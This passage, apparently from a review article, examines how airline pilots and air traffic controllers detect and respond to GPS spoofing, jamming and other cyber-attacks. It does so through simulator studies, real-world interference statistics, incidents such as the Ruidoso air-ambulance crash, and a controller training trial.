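The French-Israeli grid clearly separates the fuel reading, at the bottom of the table, from the other four events, but it gives little support for dividing those four into two groups. The false weight message got a yes for every question, including whether crews applied the right procedure, yet in their discussion the researchers put it among the events with varied and possibly inappropriate responses. They put the GPS attack in the top group, although they recorded in the grid that they could not tell whether crews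 knew an applicable procedure. They also could not draw a conclusion about the altitude mismatch.

The researchers also devised the grouping after seeing their results, and placing the German events in it takes some judgment. The load sheet could arguably go in the middle group with the false weight message, since both gave the crew new loading figures by text. But the weight message arrived in flight and openly corrected an earlier error, while the load sheet arrived before departure, when crews expect revisions. Pilots also had a procedure for entering the load sheet's figures, and following it meant entering false data.

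A more serious limitation is that the grouping, like the cue-clarity model, takes no account of whether an alarm is true. The false terrain alarm near Bergamo did little harm because the crew could see the runway and had a safe response available. The Oxford pilots had an equally clear procedure for the false collision alerts, but following it only disrupted the flight.

With that qualification, the grouping helps predict where silent attacks are likely to succeed. Crews caught the corrupted approach with a check that airlines had introduced for other reasons, and they rejected the false route because the rules required them to ask someone. No similar check or rule led them to question a gauge that showed more fuel than before. If crews routinely compared the fuel on board with the amount expected at several points during the descent, they would have a reason to look at the gauge even if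 they did not suspect an attack.

### Safe but unaware

In both experiments, the flights stayed safe and the pilots almost never suspected an attack. One reading is that they did not need to, because the right response was the same whatever the cause. Eymoz and colleagues accept this for attacks with a clear alarm and procedure. AIA and ALPA add that any information the aircraft gives pilots should be usable and should not distract them. A suspicion of attack does not meet that standard if it does not change what they do next.

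The case for attribution is strongest when one false cue follows another. AIA and ALPA warn that problems can compound when pilots cannot trust a system or check it against anything else. Inside GNSS, a trade publication, similarly notes that pilots train to handle equipment failures in every phase of flight, but that this training and the aircraft's other navigation systems may not be enough against a sophisticated spoofing attack.

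The Bergamo flight shows when it would help a crew to attribute problems to an attack. A pilot could link the false terrain alarm to the earlier GPS trouble without thinking about attackers, since a faulty signal would explain both. But no ordinary fault would easily explain a wrong altitude on the controller's screen, a wrong weight from the airline, a rising fuel reading and a drifting GPS position on one flight. Suspecting deliberate interference would give a crew a reason to check the fuel again before diverting, which they would not have if they treated the four problems as separate nuisances.

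The experiment does not show how much this matters, because no crew had to make a decision that depended on connecting the events. Unrelated faults sometimes occur on the same flight, and a crew that suspected an attack each time might waste attention or reject working instruments. For most of these events, it would have been enough for pilots to recognize that several pieces of data were wrong and check the important ones again by independent means, without deciding whether the errors were deliberate.

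Attribution may matter more for later flights than for the one affected. A corrupted database could mislead every aircraft that loads it, and a crew that goes around safely but dismisses the problem as a glitch leaves the next crew to discover it again. IFALPA and IFATCA's *Cyber Threats* (2026), a joint position of the international pilots' and controllers' federations, calls for training staff to detect and report attacks, and for rules that make reporting compulsory. A report can be useful even if the pilots cannot identify the attacker. In the French-Israeli scenario, the controller could tell any crew that asked about GPS trouble that another aircraft had reported it ten minutes earlier. A plain description of the symptom would be enough for such a warning, and specialists could look for the cause afterwards.

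Controllers and airline staff would then need to take odd reports seriously. Eymoz and colleagues suggest extending awareness training to them, because a crew trying to make sense of contradictory data may ask strange questions, and controllers and staff should help without casting doubt on the pilots' competence. The systems that controllers and airline staff use can also be attacked. In the altitude mismatch, the controller had false information while the crew's instruments were right.

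## Does flying experience help a pilot see through an attack?

Airline pilots accepted the false load sheet and overlooked the rising fuel gauges, so experience does not make a crew immune. Durieux and colleagues compared student pilots at three levels to find out whether experience helps at all, and concluded that the more experienced students reacted faster and got into less trouble. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the three test flights included an effect that GPS spoofing cannot produce, and the main statistical test did not compare the groups. A study of Boeing 737 pilots in Florida is more informative about whether pilots suspect an attack. Those pilots averaged nearly 14,000 flight hours, and only one of 36 raised the possibility of a cyber-attack unprompted.

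### Three flights in a simulated Cessna

Each of the 30 students flew three short flights. The first, from Naples to Page Field in Fort Myers, took about 15 minutes. The software falsified the distance, time and course to the next point on the route, so a student who trusted the main display would have ended up at a different airport nearby.

The second flight was a ten-minute approach to Tampa, in weather too poor for students to check their progress by looking outside. The false course led to the left runway instead of the right-hand one, and the airspeed on the main display read too high. On the third, a five-minute flight from Daytona Beach to Ormond Beach, the airspeed reading dropped to 60 knots and then to zero. The researchers expected students to hastily conclude that the engine had failed.

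| Level | Students | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners without a licence | 7 | 52.3 seconds |
| Private licence, some with an instrument rating | 14 | 46.9 seconds |
| Commercial licence or instructor rating | 9 | 42.0 seconds |

Students at every level first assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Experienced students were more likely to make a radio call when unsure, although the experiment had no controller to help them.

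### Airspeed does not come from GPS

An aircraft measures its airspeed from air pressure. FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the American regulator's handbook for pilots, explains that a forward-facing pitot tube takes in the pressure of the oncoming air, a separate port supplies the pressure of the still air, and the indicator converts the difference into a speed. *Determination of Airspeed*, a textbook chapter from the students' own university, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, also calls the indicator a pressure-measuring instrument. The simulated Cessna had an electronic cockpit, the Garmin G1000, which also uses air pressure. FAA's *G1000 System Components QuickRef Guide* states that a computer calculates the airspeed from the pitot, static and outside temperature inputs. GPS gives speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed by the effect of the wind.

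False satellite signals would therefore not make a Cessna's airspeed reading fall to zero, but a blocked pitot tube could. So a student who decided that the airspeed indicator had failed had a very good explanation. Yet Durieux and colleagues include that belief in their definition of failure on these two flights, along with starting the wrong procedure and ignoring correct readings elsewhere. Suspecting the instrument was not an error, although the other two are errors whatever the cause.

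The false airspeed probably also caused much of the danger. Some students slowed down so far that they risked a stall, and others dived steeply to regain speed. Those are natural reactions to an airspeed that reads too high or too low. They are little evidence about GPS spoofing, but the paper combines the outcomes of all three flights.

The first flight is a more realistic case of spoofing, except that the software could not falsify the map. In a real Cessna, the map would use the same false GPS position as the main display, so comparing the two would not reveal the spoofing. If the experienced students did better because they compared more screens, part of their advantage came from this flaw in the equipment.

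### The response times

Durieux and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether the three groups differed. This test produces a number, F, which is large when the group averages differ by much more than the variation among individuals would explain. They report F = 221.90 against a critical value of 7.71. At the usual 5% level, the critical value for three groups with 30 pilots in total is 3.35, and 7.71 is the critical value for two groups with three numbers each.

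The reported result matches exactly if one group is the level numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the other is the three average times. The averages of these two groups are 2 and 47.07, and the mean of their variances is 13.73:

F = (3 × 45.07² ÷ 2) ÷ 13.73 ≈ 221.9

The test therefore appears to have shown only that 42, 47 and 52 are larger than the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The same calculation would have given an even higher value, F = 6,075, if all three groups had averaged exactly 47 seconds.

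A proper test needs the individual times, but the paper gives only averages. With these averages, the difference would be significant only if the standard deviation within the groups was below about 8 seconds. That is possible, but the times at which the Oxford pilots abandoned the false glideslope varied by about 20 seconds, even though their training was much more uniform. The averages fall in the order the researchers predicted, but chance alone would produce that order about one time in five.

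The effect, if real, is modest. About ten seconds separate beginners from students with a commercial licence or instructor rating, and a Cessna at 110 knots covers 0.3 nautical miles in that time. That difference would rarely matter in cruise but could on an approach.

Durieux and colleagues suggest that experienced students were faster because they scanned their instruments more evenly. They report that students who looked longer at the main flight data took longer to notice the anomaly (r = 0.189, p = 0.041). This correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in response times, and with 30 students the p-value should be about 0.3. The paper doesn't break down the gaze figures by experience level.

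Faster scanning is a plausible benefit of experience, but this experiment adds little evidence for it. *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information* (Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues, 2023) cites better evidence from research in which experienced pilots decided faster and were also better at decisions that required combining several cues.

### Better flying or better detection?

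The evidence for a difference in outcomes looks stronger. Failures and dangerous flights varied with level (p = 0.005), although the paper does not give the counts.

Experienced students may have done better on the Tampa approach only because they were better at flying, not because they were better at spotting false information. Beginners with a few hours and no licence had to fly it without a useful view outside, which is hard even when every instrument is correct. Some might have come in dangerously low even with correct GPS data, and there were no flights on correct data for comparison. The two skills could be connected, since a pilot who finds the flying easy has more attention left to notice false information. But the students' workload ratings did not differ significantly by level, which counts slightly against that explanation.

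The analyst's yes-or-no codes for cognitive bias are consistent with the outcomes. Three biases became less common with experience: overconfidence in GPS, fixing on one source of information, and anchoring, which here meant sticking to an initial assumption such as the planned route. The differences are remarkably large. For overconfidence, the chi-squared statistic, which measures how strongly the codes depend on experience level, was 20.3 out of a possible 30 for 30 students. The paper describes no attempt to hide the students' levels from the one analyst, who may have been readier to see overconfidence in a beginner.

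Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first idea, was the most common of the four biases and about equally frequent at every level. The first idea in this experiment was instrument failure, which was reasonable on the two flights with false airspeed, so some of what the analyst coded as bias may have been sound judgment.

In the questionnaire before the flights, however, experienced students tended to have more confidence in GPS, though the difference was statistically significant only because the researchers relaxed their threshold from 5% to 10%. Students who said they understood the risks of GPS were also more confident in it (r = 0.707). Perhaps a pilot who knows when GPS fails can safely trust it the rest of the time. It may also be that some students gave high ratings whatever the question.

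### Boeing 737 pilots and the idea of an attack

The best evidence on pilots with far more experience comes from *Examining Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events on the Flight Deck* (Carroll, Rebensky and Sanchez, 2020), an FAA-funded paper from the Florida Institute of Technology. It covers a literature review, a questionnaire and a simulator study, and was presented at a symposium hosted by Embry-Riddle.

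The framework built from the review has three stages: susceptibility, detection and response. Susceptibility covers how likely people think an attack is, how much they trust their systems, and what they do to protect them. Detection means distinguishing the signs of an attack from normal system behaviour, and response is what the person then decides to do. The framework starts well before the flight, earlier than Grazioli's model, which starts when something looks odd.

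Eight factors influence the stages:

- how likely the person thinks an attack is
- what safeguards seem to cost and how well they seem to work
- trust in the system
- the system's reliability
- knowledge of the system
- knowledge or experience of cybersecurity
- how noticeable the event is
- how transparent the system is about its own workings

Only the perceived likelihood of an attack and knowledge of cybersecurity affect all three stages. General professional experience is not listed as a factor, except to the extent that it teaches people about their systems. The framework also has less evidence for the later stages, with 14 studies on susceptibility, nine on detection and six on response.

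The questionnaire went to 60 airline, 30 corporate and 18 private pilots, most of whom had more than 2,500 flight hours. Of these 108 pilots, 78% thought that cockpit systems or the electronic flight bag (a tablet with charts and other flight information) were vulnerable. Yet 89% had moderate to complete trust in the information in their cockpit, and half also used the tablet for personal purposes. Most of them knew in general terms that an attack was possible, but few seem to have considered that it could happen on their own flights.

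Only four of the pilots believed they had ever experienced a cyber event, and three of those four were among the few who had received cybersecurity training or procedures. Carroll and colleagues count four or five such pilots. Even if these were separate groups, nine pilots in all, three or more of the four reports would come from them by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Nobody checked what had actually happened, so training may have helped those pilots recognise real events, or it may have led them to blame attackers for ordinary glitches. Either way, the pilots who suspected an attack were mostly those who had learned about attacks, not simply those with many flying hours.

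The simulator study supports the same conclusion. The 36 pilots flew seven scenarios, one of which contained a cybersecurity event. One pilot mentioned cybersecurity before the researchers brought it up. The interviewer then asked directly whether the pilots had considered, or would consider, a cybersecurity issue as the cause of the conflicting information. Only five (14%) said yes, even though pilots who had not considered it could still say yes if they would. Another 23 said no and eight were unsure.

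When asked how they could know that a cyber-attack was affecting their displays, nine pilots said they could not, which was the most common answer. On a five-point scale, the pilots as a group rated their trust in the cockpit systems at 4.67 and their concern about data security at 1.50.

Because only 36 pilots took part, the true share who would think of an attack unprompted could be as high as about 15%. Carroll and colleagues presented their results as slides, which give much less detail than a full paper. The project's later papers cover ordinary conflicts between information sources, so they add no detail about the cybersecurity event. But the low figure agrees with the French-Israeli experiment, in which one of eight crews mentioned cybersecurity, and with the results from the Embry-Riddle students.

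### Why many hours may not be enough

Experience teaches pilots what normal and faulty systems look like. *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021) describes how modern cockpits have changed the task. Pilots used to match instrument readings to situations they remembered. Now technology does much of the interpretation, and pilots have to judge whether the information from different sources is consistent. Memory is a poor guide to a well-made false signal, because the signal looks like the readings from hundreds of ordinary flights. Pilots can detect it when it conflicts with another source, but to interpret that conflict they have to know where each display gets its data.

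Pittorie and colleagues asked 25 of the 737 pilots how they had decided between conflicting sources, usually the tablet and either a certified display or the controller. Of 85 comments about what influenced them, 19 concerned training or procedures, 15 concerned how a source works, and about ten concerned earlier experience with the situation or with errors in the source. These are the pilots' own explanations, which may differ from what drove their choices.

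In the team's model, based on these interviews, pilots who do not notice the conflict act on the primary source, usually the certified display, and those short of time also tend to rely on familiar procedures and sources. This is a good habit on almost every flight, but it would mislead pilots if an attacker had falsified the certified display. Long experience of that display being right would probably strengthen the habit. In another paper on the 737 study, Carroll, Rebensky and colleagues found that pilots were more likely to detect and investigate conflicts when the tablet's information was more closely integrated into the instrument panel.

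Readiness to call someone may be the most valuable benefit that Durieux and colleagues attribute to experience, because it helps even when the pilot hasn't diagnosed the problem correctly. A pilot who reports a broken instrument can get the same help as one who reports an attack, provided the controller has correct information.

Carroll and colleagues found that the 737 pilots seemed to treat the cyber event like any other anomaly, and they argue that this is not necessarily bad. For pilots without cybersecurity training, following the usual procedures may be the best response available. But these pilots will learn little about attacks from ordinary flying, because they will remember any attack they meet as a fault. Pilots who regularly fly through known satellite interference, however, can learn what false data look like and hear afterwards what caused them.

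## Do crews in real flights behave as the simulators suggest?

Since late 2023, airline crews have encountered false satellite positions on tens of thousands of flights. As in the simulator experiments, crews can overlook a false position that sets off no alarm, and they come to distrust a terrain warning system that keeps giving false alarms. The main difference is that real crews often report interference, largely because they know where to expect it, whereas simulator pilots almost never suspected it unless the researchers had raised the subject. The field evidence mainly shows what can happen, because nobody has counted how often real crews respond wrongly.

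Airliners are rarely the target of this interference. Armed forces jam and spoof satellite signals to stop drones, missiles and ships, and civil aircraft nearby receive the same signals. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, found no example of a direct attack on a civil aircraft. These flights are therefore limited evidence of how crews would respond to an attacker trying to deceive them. The false position typically jumps by 60 to more than 200 nautical miles, which should be far easier to notice than the slow drift on the simulated flight to Bergamo.

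### What the statistics count

The longest data series comes from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically, from a programme with more than 300 operators. OPSGROUP relied on researchers who looked for false positions in aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, includes a year of reports from one unnamed region beside a conflict zone. The training company FlightSafety International cites a worldwide figure from the FAA. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, counts voluntary reports in an American safety database.

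| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IATA | 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) | Losses of the GPS signal, whether or not the crew reported them |
| OPSGROUP | 41,000 from 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Flights whose broadcasts showed a false position |
| FlightSafety International | 900 a day in June 2025 | Spoofing reports worldwide, according to the FAA |
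| CANSO | 2,653 in 2024 | Reports of jamming or spoofing in one region, 799 of them spoofing |
| AOPA | About six a year until 2023, 50 in 2024, 40 in 2025 | Voluntary crew reports of GPS interference |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be added or plotted as one trend. IATA's rate has doubled since 2021 but barely rose in 2025, although late data may still raise it. The rate is a poor measure of spoofing because a spoofed receiver still has a signal, and IATA is only now developing a separate measure. OPSGROUP's total works out at about 1,300 flights a day, below its stated average of 1,500. CANSO cites the same report for more than 3,000 incidents a day, which matches neither number.

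Spoofing has since spread to more places, but it has not necessarily affected more flying time. In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) found more spoofing events in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of flight minutes with spoofing. They suggest there may have been less spoofing around Israel.

### How one false position spreads

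Suppose an airliner is passing Cyprus when its GPS receiver starts giving a false position, time and altitude. The false position is Beirut airport, as was usual in that area until late August 2024. OPSGROUP counts at least 16 important aircraft systems that use GPS data, and crews generally cannot disconnect the receiver from all of them.

The clock may look wrong first. It gets its time from GPS and can jump hours into the past or future. The text link with controllers stamps each message with that time, so computers on the ground may reject the messages as too old or not yet due. The crew then has to go back to voice radio, as do other affected crews on the same frequency.

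Newer versions of the FMS select whichever position source appears most accurate, and a spoofed GPS receiver can report high accuracy. Once the FMS accepts a false position in Beirut, it may reject the real radio beacons around Cyprus because they seem too far away, which removes one of the cross-checks that could expose the error. Older inertial units are unaffected in flight. Many built since about 2010 use GPS to correct their position, so spoofing can make it wrong, but they also keep an uncorrected position that stays independent of GPS.

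The map now shows the aircraft somewhere it isn't, and the autopilot may turn to rejoin a route the aircraft never left. A small shift can be more dangerous than a large one. Several crews told OPSGROUP that they had almost landed on the wrong one of two parallel runways during a visual approach, after the map had subtly led them towards it. Many of the Oxford pilots recognised the false glideslope by looking outside, but this evidently gives less protection when there are two similar runways and the map points to the wrong one.

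Terrain warnings are often the last to go wrong. EGPWS uses GPS altitude to calculate the aircraft's height above the ground, so a false altitude can trigger a "Pull Up" warning in the cruise or much later. The basic GPWS functions keep working because they use a radio altimeter, which measures height directly. Some weather radars receive GPS data through the EGPWS computer, and crews have reported thunderstorms missing from the display after spoofing, though radio interference could also explain this.

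The effects of interference can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes. EGPWS can retain the false altitude after the receiver has recovered, so the alarm may sound on approach to an airport far from any interference.

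A receiver can also appear to recover from spoofing and fail again later. It stores orbit data for each satellite, including false data for satellites that are still below the horizon. When those satellites rise, perhaps hours later, the receiver may combine their real signals with the false orbits. A United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 encountered spoofing early on, and its track remained erratic for the whole journey. OPSGROUP considers the stored false data a plausible but unproven explanation.

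Crews need to know these connections to diagnose the problem. Telling the FMS to ignore GPS does not switch off the receiver or protect EGPWS, but OPSGROUP found a common belief that it does both. A crew that takes this correct first step could still be surprised by a terrain alarm an hour later. According to IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation*, interference can even affect systems that nobody had recognised as dependent on satellites.

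Romano and colleagues showed the value of an independent source in a simulation without a pilot. They fed false satellite data to a model of an F-16 fighter and varied which of its inputs came from the false signal. In the circular and polygonal patterns they describe, every crash occurred when the aircraft also derived its heading from that signal. With a true heading, it could still fly the wrong way but did not crash. The model made no cross-checks, so it is a poor guide to how often false satellite data would endanger an airliner.

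### What crews told OPSGROUP

The OPSGROUP survey drew 1,997 responses, 96% of them from pilots. Just over half of respondents worked for airlines and a quarter in business aviation. About 1,500 had experienced spoofing. Overall, 77% reported a moderate or greater effect on workload, and about 70% rated their concern for flight safety as very high or extreme.

These are opinions from people who chose to answer a survey about spoofing, and pilots who had flown through the eastern Mediterranean without difficulty had less reason to reply. OPSGROUP warns against concluding that 74% of all crews have encountered spoofing. The survey also asked whether spoofing had led to unsafe situations. Those answers would have been the most useful to compare with the simulator results, but OPSGROUP did not publish them.

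Controllers provide a partial check because they can see what an aircraft does even if its crew notices nothing. Controllers in the workgroup regularly saw aircraft leave airports in Cyprus, Israel and Lebanon on the wrong track, sometimes towards restricted areas, and the crews were often unaware. CANSO describes a case from April 2024 in which an aircraft took off in clear weather and turned right instead of left, towards high ground and oncoming arrivals. The controller noticed the conflict and gave the crew new headings.

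In the region CANSO describes, crews needed navigation help from controllers in 513 of the 2,653 reported cases, or 19%. Controllers recorded 41 sideways departures from a clearance, or fewer than 2% of the reports. That low share is mildly reassuring, but not every report involved a false position, and an unknown number of affected flights went unreported.

### False terrain warnings in flight

Another of CANSO's cases from April 2024 closely resembles the terrain alarm in the Oxford experiment. The weather was clear and the crew was on an ILS approach when a false ground-proximity warning sounded. The crew broke off the approach and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published altitude for a missed approach was 2,000 feet. The aircraft climbed at about 4,700 feet a minute, so fast that it overshot the crew's selected altitude by 500 feet. No other aircraft was above it,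 and the crew landed safely on the next approach.

CANSO gives two versions of where the incident began. In its summary, the aircraft is at 1,800 feet, turning towards the runway with clearance to land, while in its appendix it is at 3,000 feet and still flying outbound. Both versions agree on the climb, the overshoot and the outcome, so the discrepancy matters little for the crew's response, but it shows that even a well-known case can be loosely documented.

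A false alarm during cruise can be more dangerous. In June 2024, an aircraft at 37,000 feet climbed in response to a terrain warning while another was approaching at 38,000 feet. It reached 37,400 feet before descending, which left 600 feet of vertical separation instead of the required 1,000. No mountain is that high, so the crew could in principle have ruled out the warning at once. Some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed quickly became dangerously low after climbing like this, because an airliner at cruising altitude has little spare power for a steep climb. A terrain warning also suppresses TCAS instructions to avoid other aircraft, so a false one can remove that protection just as the aircraft begins an unexpected climb.

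Not every crew climbs after a terrain alarm. The region in CANSO's report recorded 32 terrain alarms and nine climbs without clearance in 2024. If an alarm caused each of the nine, 28% of the alarms led to a climb without clearance, compared with the two-thirds of Oxford pilots who went around after their first alarm. The gap may exist because real crews have learned to distrust the alarms, but some may have climbed with clearance, and others had alarms at altitudes where they could safely disregard them.

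The evidence that crews ignore or disable these warnings is almost entirely descriptive. OPSGROUP reports that false alarms have become so common that crews treat warnings with suspicion and react late. Some airlines allow crews to switch off the look-ahead part of EGPWS in the cruise. OPSGROUP also reports that a sizeable number of operators and crews reset GPS receivers or EGPWS in flight by pulling circuit breakers, even without official approval. It gives no rate for any of this. Both OPSGROUP and CANSO fear that a crew will disregard a genuine warning, but neither cites a case in which this has happened.

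### Washington, Grozny and Ruidoso

On 1 March 2025, several airliners near Washington National airport received false collision alerts. AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* (2025) quotes one crew, at about 1,200 feet, reporting "something diving straight onto us". Another crew received two traffic advisories. The FAA said there was no conflicting traffic. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that pilots took evasive action.

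Tests of counter-drone equipment probably caused the alerts. Shepardson's *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* attributes this explanation to the FAA and US Senator Ted Cruz. The Secret Service denied testing anything that day. In a letter the following month, House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote that the FAA had found the Secret Service operating its system outside the agreed requirements. If testing was the cause, radio interference triggered the alerts by accident, and nobody was trying to deceive the pilots.

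The crews' reactions fit the Oxford results, in which nearly every pilot obeyed the first false orders. But the two crews that AirlineGeeks describes had only one or two alerts each, so their reactions cannot show whether real crews would also turn TCAS down after four or five. The crews also had an unusually strong reason to take the alerts seriously, because 67 people had died in a mid-air collision near the same airport about a month earlier (Fortune, 2025).

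Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 encountered both jamming and spoofing on 25 December 2024, but a missile brought it down. According to CANSO, the crew reported losing both GPS receivers on the way to Grozny, in Russia, and asked for help to fly an approach using a ground beacon. A false terrain alarm sounded and the aircraft's recorded time shifted. After the first approach failed, the controller twice raised the possibility of a satellite approach, and the crew had to repeat that it had no GPS. The missile struck the aircraft as it was leaving the area, and the aircraft later crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. The crash is therefore not evidence that pilots cannot cope with spoofing, since the crew had identified the affected system and asked for a suitable alternative.

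The third case is harder to interpret. On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. US accident investigators give this sequence in NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell on a clear, moonless night. |
| 00:00 | A controller tells the crew it is 1,000 feet too high. The pilot reports losing GPS, asks for a heading and requests a satellite approach. |
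| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the military stop jamming. Soon afterwards, the pilot requests the ILS instead. |
| 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military, and normal tracking data return within three minutes. |
| 00:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso from about 31 miles away and receives clearance for a visual approach. |
| 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming. Tracking data become sparse again as the aircraft begins its descent. |
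| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the Capitan Mountains at about 9,950 feet. |

The report establishes that the military was jamming GPS in the area, that the pilot reported losing it, and that the crew's briefing included a notice of the jamming. It also shows that the crew had changed to a visual approach, which does not require GPS, and then turned towards an airport on the other side of mountains. Three other aircraft lost GPS at about the same time, and one of their crews had trouble identifying a ground beacon. This is limited but useful evidence that going back to older navigation methods is not always easy.

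The report does not name a cause. It doesn't say whether the pilots had read the notice, how much of the mountains they could see, whether they had regained GPS for the last few minutes, or whether a terrain warning sounded. Losing GPS might have left them without a reliable map of the high ground, or it might have made no difference once they decided to fly by sight. The outage of the airport's automatic weather broadcast may also have contributed. Without a local pressure setting for the altimeter, neither instrument approach was authorised.

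Some accounts already treat GPS jamming as a factor in the New Mexico crash, but in August 2026 investigators were still examining whether it had contributed (Walsh, 2026, *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident*). UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the NTSB's report as the agency's first to find that GPS jamming was a factor, and AOPA describes the crash as apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) notes that investigators will not identify the cause until their final report in 2027, and cites experts who think the crew should have been able to land using ground aids or by sight.

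### Four comparisons with the simulators

In both simulators and real flights, crews miss false data when the aircraft turns smoothly, no alarm sounds, and the display looks normal. In real flights, a controller often exposes the error, as happened on the way to Hanover and Bergamo. However, real spoofing usually offers more clues than simulated attacks do. Jamming often comes first, the clock may jump, and a false position fixed at an airport gives a ground speed of zero. Romano and colleagues find that false positions now often move in circles, but their examples move at about 70 to 200 km/h, still much too slow for a cruising airliner.

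Real crews have filed thousands of interference reports, while hardly any of the Florida or Bergamo pilots mentioned an attack unprompted. The real crews could identify the cause more easily, since they could attribute the trouble to a known military source without supposing that anyone wanted to deceive them. Even so, Franklin (2026) points out in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for EASA's air operations community, that crews may at first be unsure whether they have a technical fault, a problem confined to their own aircraft or one that affects the whole area.

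The Oxford pilots improvised when they disabled warning systems after the false alarms had begun. Some real crews follow a company procedure and switch off only part of EGPWS before they enter a spoofing area, which keeps the basic radio-altimeter warnings. The unofficial resets are closer to what the Oxford pilots did, although they are meant to restore the system. Repeated false alarms seem to reduce pilots' trust in both settings, but only the experiment measured how quickly.

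**Workload.** False data increased workload in both the survey and the experiments, but their scales differ too much to compare the size of the increase. In real flights, one false position can also produce a long series of messages from different systems, which the simulators mostly left out. Some crews told OPSGROUP that they had missed valid warnings among those caused by spoofing. But in real flights a second pilot and a controller can share the work, whereas the Munich and Oxford pilots flew alone.

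### Who reports, and who already knew

Interference reports come largely from crews who identified the interference, so they cannot show how often crews fail to do so. A crew that never notices a false position has nothing to report, and one that blames a faulty receiver will probably write a maintenance entry instead. Crews who do identify interference do not always report it. According to CANSO, they sometimes decide based on how severe the effects were. Crews who encounter spoofing every week also grow tired of reporting it, as one comment to OPSGROUP shows: "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting".

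A rough comparison suggests that most spoofed flights in CANSO's region produced no report. The region's 799 spoofing reports average about 67 a month, whereas OPSGROUP's tracking data show between 231 and 5,655 spoofed flights in a single summer month in each of the 12 worst-affected regions it lists. CANSO doesn't name its region, and spoofing was heavier that summer than earlier in the year, but the conclusion holds unless the region had far less spoofing than any of those 12. Recorded flight data could fill part of this gap. IATA mentions a proposal to analyse EGPWS alarms linked to interference, which could show what crews did after alarms they never reported.

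The comparison is still less direct because crews flying to Larnaca or Tel Aviv can study maps of recent spoofing, discuss it before departure and hear other pilots report it on the radio. They are more like the Munich pilots who received a true warning than those who saw the false needle without one. The first known wave of spoofing, around Baghdad in September 2023, is a better match for an unexpected attack. OPSGROUP received about 20 reports of uncertain positions, wrong clocks and apparent failures of the inertial units. Some crews could no longer navigate without a controller's help, and one aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance. These cases support the concern that surprise makes spoofing harder to handle, though voluntary reports cannot show how many other crews coped without difficulty.

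Even when an official notice warns of jamming, pilots may not know in advance that they will encounter it. The notice in the Ruidoso crew's briefing defined the jammed area by coded coordinates and distances, which AOPA says take time to decode. The pilots had 51 minutes between receiving the call and taking off.

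## Which training and cockpit warnings make a difference?

The best evidence that training helps people handle false navigation data comes from ships. Seafarers who heard a briefing on cyber threats coped better with satellite spoofing than those who had a routine briefing. Air traffic controllers also improved during a half-day course, although practice alone could explain that. Regulators give airline crews plenty of advice about satellite interference but few binding rules. A cockpit alarm could also help, provided attacks are common enough on the route that most alarms are real.

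### Eight controllers in Malmö

Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, tested a course on eight Swedish controllers, who averaged 18 years of experience and had no previous training on cyber-attacks. The simulator falsified ADS-B data in six ways. An aircraft might report a wrong altitude and speed, stop in mid-air for a few seconds, turn without an instruction, ignore instructions, send an invalid or emergency code, or appear twice under one identity. The controllers had to identify the affected aircraft and the type of attack.

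Each controller completed three 25-minute runs, the first of which was unscored practice. Before the second, the researchers briefly described the attacks, and before the third they showed an animated video of how each attack looks in the simulator. Controllers earned 100 points for a correct report within a minute and fewer for a later correct one. They lost 100 points for a wrong report or for making no report within eight minutes. The researchers then adjusted the points for how hard each type of attack was to detect, and divided the total by the number of attacks.

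The average score rose from −391 to −199, and seven of the eight controllers improved. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05), but it may well be due to practice. The controllers were using unfamiliar software, with typed commands instead of a radio, and had already used it in two runs before the third. Hagl and colleagues accept that practice, the video or both could explain the gain, though they credit the training in their abstract. A second group that completed the third run without seeing the video would have helped separate the effect of the video from that of practice. The controllers with the worst scores in the second run also made some of the largest gains, which is partly to be expected because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

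The scores are also strangely low. A controller could lose at most 100 points for one missed attack or wrong report, so an average of −391 per attack implies nearly four penalties per attack, only one of which can be for missing the attack itself. If the published formula is complete, the controllers made about three wrong reports per real attack in the second run and at least one in the third. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from fewer wrong reports rather than more detected attacks, but the paper does not separate the two. Fewer wrong reports would still be useful, because a controller who dismisses a real aircraft as a fake could cause a collision.

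The controllers knew that attacks were coming, and the software attacked roughly a third of the aircraft, so it made sense to guess freely. One participant said that such situations occur "rarely, almost never" at work.

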